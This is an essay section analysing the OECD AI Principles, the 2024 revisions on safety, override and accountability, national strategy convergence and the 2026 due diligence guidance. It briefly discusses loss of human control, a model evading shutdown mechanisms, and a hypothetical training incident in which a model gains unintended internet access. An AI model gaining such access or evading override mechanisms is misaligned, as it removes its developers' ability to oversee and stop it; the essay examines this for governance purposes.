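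The OECD has since produced more practical help, adding to a catalogue that held over 700 tools for trustworthy AI at the time of the review. In February 2026, almost seven years after the principles, it published due diligence guidance for companies. Petterson writes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance is intended to help companies implement both the AI Principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Under the Guidelines, people can bring a complaint against a company to a national office that offers mediation but cannot impose penalties. The guidance may therefore make it easier to challenge a company's use of AI, but it does not address governments that neglect their own commitments.

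### The borrowed definition

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system is the clearest sign of its influence on binding law, and more direct evidence than any count of national strategies. According to the OECD's review, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the November 2023 version, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The AI Act uses almost identical words, which legislators are unlikely to have arrived at independently.

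The definition helps to settle which products a law covers, so a company that sells the same software in several countries benefits if they all use the same one. But a definition creates no duties. A parliament could copy the OECD's wording exactly and impose no requirements on the systems it describes, or exempt most of them.

Prabhakar and colleagues list risk management, documentation and human oversight among the obligations the AI Act places on providers of high-risk systems. Each has some counterpart in the OECD principles. This similarity is weaker evidence of influence than the shared definition, because the EU had another source for the same ideas in earlier guidelines from the European Commission's own expert group.

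The OECD also adapted its own text to match others. In 2023 it replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly for "alignment with other international processes". Of the OECD's 38 members, 22 belong to the EU, so many of the same governments had a say in both texts. The shared wording may owe as much to those governments keeping their own positions consistent as to the authority of the Recommendation.

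### Whether national strategies have converged

If the principles had a strong effect, national AI strategies should have become more alike on the subjects the principles cover. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for strategies in 205 countries and found that 95 had one. They excluded strategies that were unavailable or not in English, which left 74 documents, including updated versions. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles appeared in each strategy and charted the results by year of publication.

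| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

Nearly all governments support research and ethical AI. The OECD principles favour both, but governments have reason to invest in a promising industry without the OECD's advice. Agreement is much weaker on human rights and regulation, which would place more limits on what governments and companies can do. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of "ethics washing", where strategies use ethical language without substantial commitments. The figure for human rights may somewhat overstate the gap, because it covers only strategies that treat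 human rights as a goal, and others may mention them as a principle.

The study was not designed to test the OECD's influence, and its published results do not separate adherents from other countries. Nigeria was not an adherent at the time of the OECD's review, yet its 2024 strategy also emphasises responsible data practices. The OECD's ideas may have spread beyond the governments that accepted them, or governments may tend to choose such language anyway. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that later strategies adopted terms set by the early strategies of Canada, China and Finland, and they describe the causes of convergence as "underexplored". In addition, 26 of the 74 strategies date from 2019 or earlier, and governments had probably begun drafting many of those before ministers adopted the Recommendation in May 2019.

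National strategies in Africa closely match the African Union's continental strategy, although it is not binding. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with limited capacity to make AI policy used the continental strategy as a blueprint. The match is much looser in the Nordic and Baltic countries, whose regional strategy is closer to a declaration of values. The comparison covers only three regions, too few to establish a rule, but it suggests that a voluntary text has more effect when it is detailed enough to copy. The OECD's definition of an AI system is detailed enough, but most of its ten principles leave the details to governments.

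## Catastrophic risk and the revisions of the text, 2023 to 2026

Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is one of the principles that leave the details open. Under the OECD's 2019 wording, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or "other adverse conditions". AI actors should manage risks that include bias and risks to privacy, digital security and safety.

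Critics complain that the principle barely addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm, including through misuse or loss of human control over AI. Its wording does cover some of this risk. Developers can foresee that someone might misuse a model to help design a pathogen, and a company that released the model without safeguards would struggle to call the risk reasonable. The principle also applies before a system reaches the public, because the lifecycle it covers begins with design.

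However, the 2019 text does not mention dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a developer could follow Principle 1.4 without specifically testing for them. It also does not define "unreasonable" or set a level of risk at which a developer should stop training a model. The text barely covers loss of control. Until governments changed it in 2023, the definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", which did not fit well with a system pursuing goals that nobody had meant to give it. The nearest safeguard was the "capacity for human determination" in Principle 1.2, but Clarke had pointed out that a company could satisfy this with an override it never used.

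### Who makes the charge, and the reply

Much of the criticism on this subject is not aimed at the OECD. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues first circulated in 2023, faulted AI governance in general for barely addressing autonomous systems. That criticism applies to the OECD principles only to the extent that their wording has the same fault. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another of the paper's authors, were also helping the OECD with its work on future risks in 2023.

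Some governments that had accepted the Recommendation were more specific in their replies to the questionnaire for the OECD's 2024 review. Some recommended ways of keeping the principles relevant, such as assessing whether they applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One government thought that more work might be needed to assess how effective the principles were, "particularly in tackling risks posed by frontier AI systems", and wanted further standards and techniques for checking such systems. These governments were asking for assessments and did not report that the principles had failed. But respondents widely ranked the governance of advanced AI as the most important and urgent policy priority.

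The reply to the charge is that the omission was sensible. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 update, says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation handles through horizon scanning. A disclaimer says the post's views are its authors' own. AlgorithmWatch, the group that reported on the European Commission's lost red lines, has similarly argued for focusing on accountability for AI rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

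This is a good argument about priorities. A loan applicant rejected because of a faulty system has a complaint today, and the principles still don't settle who must answer it. The argument is weaker as a defence of the text, because the text could address both concerns. Records of how a company built a system, and a named organisation accountable for it, would help to investigate both a biased credit model and a model that escaped its developer's control. The distinction between tangible and hypothetical risks was also shifting, and by 2024 the OECD cited loss of control in its own review as a reason to amend Principle 1.4.

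### The OECD's work on future risks

The OECD had begun discussing catastrophic risk from AI before ChatGPT launched. On 20 October 2022, its AI and foresight staff held a closed workshop with 11 outside experts, four of them from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the OECD's summary, the participants agreed that future AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that these merited governments' attention. They thought safety research had fallen behind the growth in capabilities. They also expected an important milestone when systems combining large general-purpose models with reinforcement learning (training by reward) began to interact directly with the world, for example through the internet.

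Their agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because several of the 11 worked at institutes devoted to extreme risks, and the OECD described the meeting as an initial discussion focused on the long term, with broader input to follow. Still, the workshop shows that a year and a half before governments revised the principles, OECD staff had heard people who knew the technology argue for taking catastrophic risk seriously.

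The OECD also published *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guest article on its AI policy site that called AI possibly "the ultimate existential risk". It recommended a precautionary rule for AGI, "do not develop if safety is not proven", and suggested that controls on computing hardware might be the only way to enforce such a rule once small teams could build powerful models. Like the later post in defence of the principles, it had a disclaimer, and neither article is evidence of an OECD position.

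The Expert Group on AI Futures was a more lasting commitment. It had 54 members from at least 21 countries when it first met on 13 July 2023. Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry co-chaired it. Other staff of OpenAI and DeepMind had taken part in AIGO, and both companies were represented again, but so were Access Now and the AI Now Institute, which campaign on the present harms of technology. The group was to list possible future risks and benefits, choose priorities, develop scenarios, look for gaps in governance and make recommendations to governments.

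Members supported faster work on international agreements to manage AI's harms, but the OECD's record of the meeting shows that they disagreed about whether AGI was possible, whether it might threaten human existence, and how much time such questions deserved compared with the immediate effects of narrower systems. Some thought governments tended to regulate too early on the basis of "hypothetical harms". The group decided to respect these differences rather than force a consensus. That was reasonable for a foresight group, but it helps explain why its discussions did not translate easily into a text that every adherent had to accept.

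In November 2024 the OECD published a paper on future AI risks and benefits which, according to JD Supra, stressed the need for proactive governance. By then it had also begun to consider thresholds, which Principle 1.4 leaves out. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a developer has to take extra precautions or stop. It might be an amount of computing power used in training, or a result on a test of dangerous capabilities.

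The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* invited comments until 1 October 2024. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that Rotenberg founded, lists comments to the OECD on AI risks with that date. The OECD (2025) reported in a summary of the expert group's November 2024 meeting that 45 participants had contributed to the consultation and 166 members of its own network of experts had answered a parallel survey. Inviting the public was an improvement on 2019, even though few took part.

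The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a further discussion that it convened with the UK AI Security Institute at the AI Action Summit. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks with thresholds above which they would consider a risk unacceptable, but the governments' principles still had no equivalent.

### What changed in May 2024

Governments adopted the revised text on 3 May 2024. The table compares the clauses that changed most on safety, misuse, accountability and challenges to decisions.

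| Subject | 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | No "unreasonable safety risk" (1.4) | No unreasonable "safety and/or security risks" (1.4) |
| Stopping a system | No clause | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways (1.4) |
| Misuse | Systems should remain safe under foreseeable misuse (1.4) | The same, plus safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose (1.2) |
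| Human role | "Capacity for human determination" (1.2) | "Capacity for human agency and oversight" (1.2) |
| Accountability | One sentence (1.5) | The same sentence, plus traceability and risk management from 1.4, responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users (1.5) |
| Understanding a result | Information that lets people affected understand the outcome (1.3) | Plain information on data, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" (1.3) |
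| Challenging a result | Plain information on factors and logic for people harmed (1.3) | Information that lets people harmed challenge the output (1.3) |
| Bias as a risk to manage | "Bias" (1.4) | "Harmful bias" (1.5) |

The clause on stopping a system is the main addition on catastrophic risk. The OECD's review proposed it in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its conditions are broad. A system need only risk causing "undue harm" or exhibit "undesired behaviour", so operators should be ready to intervene before anyone is hurt.

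The clause is much less demanding about the intervention itself. Operators should have the means to stop a system but are not required to use them, so Clarke's objection to the override button applies to the new wording as well. The Universal Guidelines, by contrast, require an institution to shut down a system that it can no longer control. The clause also does not require anyone to test whether the mechanisms work, which matters most for a system capable of evading them.

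The drafting also makes it unclear who should install the mechanisms. In 2019, two of the three sentences in 1.4 began by assigning a duty to AI actors. Governments moved both to Principle 1.5, and the three sentences now in 1.4 of the OECD's text are about "AI systems" and "mechanisms" that should be in place. AI actors are responsible for the override only indirectly, through 1.5, which makes them accountable for all the principles according to their roles. A cloud provider, a model developer and a company that builds a product on the model could each argue that the mechanism was someone else's job.

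The new wording on misuse in Principle 1.2 is the part of the text that comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. The review gave cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what malicious users might attempt. A developer that takes the clause seriously would have to find out what such users could do with its model, because it cannot design safeguards otherwise. But the clause does not state this requirement explicitly, and the safeguards need only be appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of the art".

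Principle 1.5 has grown from one sentence to three paragraphs, but much of the addition is existing text moved from elsewhere. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, show how much this can distort a comparison. They had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in national AI rules to the OECD principles. After the revision, they moved the requirements on risk to accountability, and accountability's share of the total rose to 32 per cent, although the national rules had not changed.

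The substantive additions are references to responsible business conduct and to co-operation along the supply chain, and a longer list of risks. The list now includes labour rights and intellectual property, which, according to the review, had become a much greater concern with the rise of generative AI. It still does not include large-scale harm or loss of control.

### Whether the revision weakened the right to challenge a decision

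A reader who compares the 2019 and 2024 texts could conclude that governments diluted the original on challenging decisions and on bias. Under the 2019 version of Principle 1.3, a person harmed by a system was to be able to challenge the outcome on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic. The 2024 version moved the plain information to the clause about understanding. Everyone affected, harmed or not, is now to receive it, but only "where feasible and useful", and it may also cover the sources of the data. The change is easy to misread, and Giardini and Fritz reverse it when they write that plain information now serves to challenge a result rather than to understand it.

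This change helps a loan applicant whom the bank accepted at a high interest rate, who no longer needs to show harm before asking for a plain explanation. But it weakens the promise to an applicant whom the bank rejected. The bank should still provide information that makes a challenge possible, and the phrase "where feasible and useful" does not qualify that duty. However, the information no longer has to be plain or include the factors and logic behind the decision. If the bank says that a plain explanation isn't feasible, the text does not identify anyone who could overrule it.

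Governments also replaced "outcome" with "output" in these clauses. A credit score is an output, while the refusal of a loan is an outcome for the applicant. If a bank employee makes the final decision, the bank could argue that the applicant may dispute only the score. That argument would fail if the system itself made the decision, because the Recommendation counts decisions among a system's outputs. In its list of changes, the OECD describes the revision of 1.3 as clarifying the information that AI actors should provide. That description is fair for the clause on understanding, but the new wording is somewhat weaker for people harmed by a decision.

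The change from "bias" to "harmful bias" is smaller. According to the review, the risk to address was bias that leads to unfairness, discrimination or the reinforcement of stereotypes and inequalities. This makes sense, because in statistics bias can mean any systematic deviation, and some deviations are harmless or even deliberate. But a company may decide for itself that a pattern it has found is not harmful, and stop investigating. Either wording would cover a model that marks down everyone from one district, and Principle 1.2 still includes non-discrimination and equality, which governments moved to the front of its list of values. The narrower term would matter mainly in doubtful cases, before anyone has shown harm.

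### What the guidance for companies left out

The due diligence guidance of February 2026 was a chance to supply the detail that the revised principles still lacked. It disappointed civil society groups, though not chiefly because of catastrophic risk. OECD Watch, a civil society network that monitors the OECD's standards for companies, wrote in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The network wanted a list of harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, with worked examples. It also objected that the guidance does not cover governments' use of AI, including possible misuse by repressive governments.

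A list of harms would date quickly, and companies might treat anything missing from it as permitted. But a hospital or manufacturer that buys an AI system has less experience of its dangers than the company that built it, and would benefit most from examples. OECD Watch had spent two years pressing for stronger wording, so its disappointment partly reflects how much it asked for. But the gaps it describes are specific, and readers can check them against the guidance.

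OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful. The guidance applies the OECD's six due diligence steps to AI, from identifying harms to providing remedy, and stresses consulting the people affected at every step. It also distinguishes three groups: suppliers of inputs such as finance, hardware and data; companies that develop and deploy AI; and businesses that use it. Principle 1.5 does not make this distinction, which would help resolve the dispute between the bank and the software firm. OECD Watch recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints about AI harms, and plans to press the OECD to focus its promised online case models on the leading risks.

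### A training incident as a test of the revised text

Suppose an American company is training a new model, the model gains limited internet access that nobody meant to give it, and the company halts training while it investigates. The experts at the OECD's 2022 workshop had already named internet access as one way such systems might begin to act directly on the world.

The principles cover this case because the company is an AI actor, the United States is an adherent, and the lifecycle includes building and testing a model, even one the public cannot yet use. Under Principle 1.5, the company should have been managing risks throughout training, including the obvious risk of a model's route to the internet, and keeping records good enough to reconstruct what happened. Under the new clause in Principle 1.4, it should have had a way to override or shut down the model. The 2019 text already included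 the duties on risk and records, so the revision added only the duty to have an override or shutdown mechanism.

None of these clauses requires a pause in training. If the company had cut the model's connection, recorded the incident and resumed training the next day, it could still have claimed to follow every clause. The override clause also doesn't specify how fast or reliable the mechanism should be, so one that took hours to stop a model might still comply.

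Responsibility is easier to assign here than in the loan case because one company both builds and runs the model, but checking what the company did is harder. Principle 1.5 mentions "responses to inquiry" without specifying who may inquire, and Principle 1.3 sets no deadline for disclosing an incident and does not require anyone to notify a government. The OECD's committee reviews the actions of governments, not companies, and American officials could demand the records only under American law. An outside group could file a complaint with the national office that handles the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but only if the group knew about the incident.

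The company would also decide for itself when to resume. Principle 1.4 has no test that a developer must pass before restarting a system it has stopped, and the principles alone do not require it to get anyone else's agreement.
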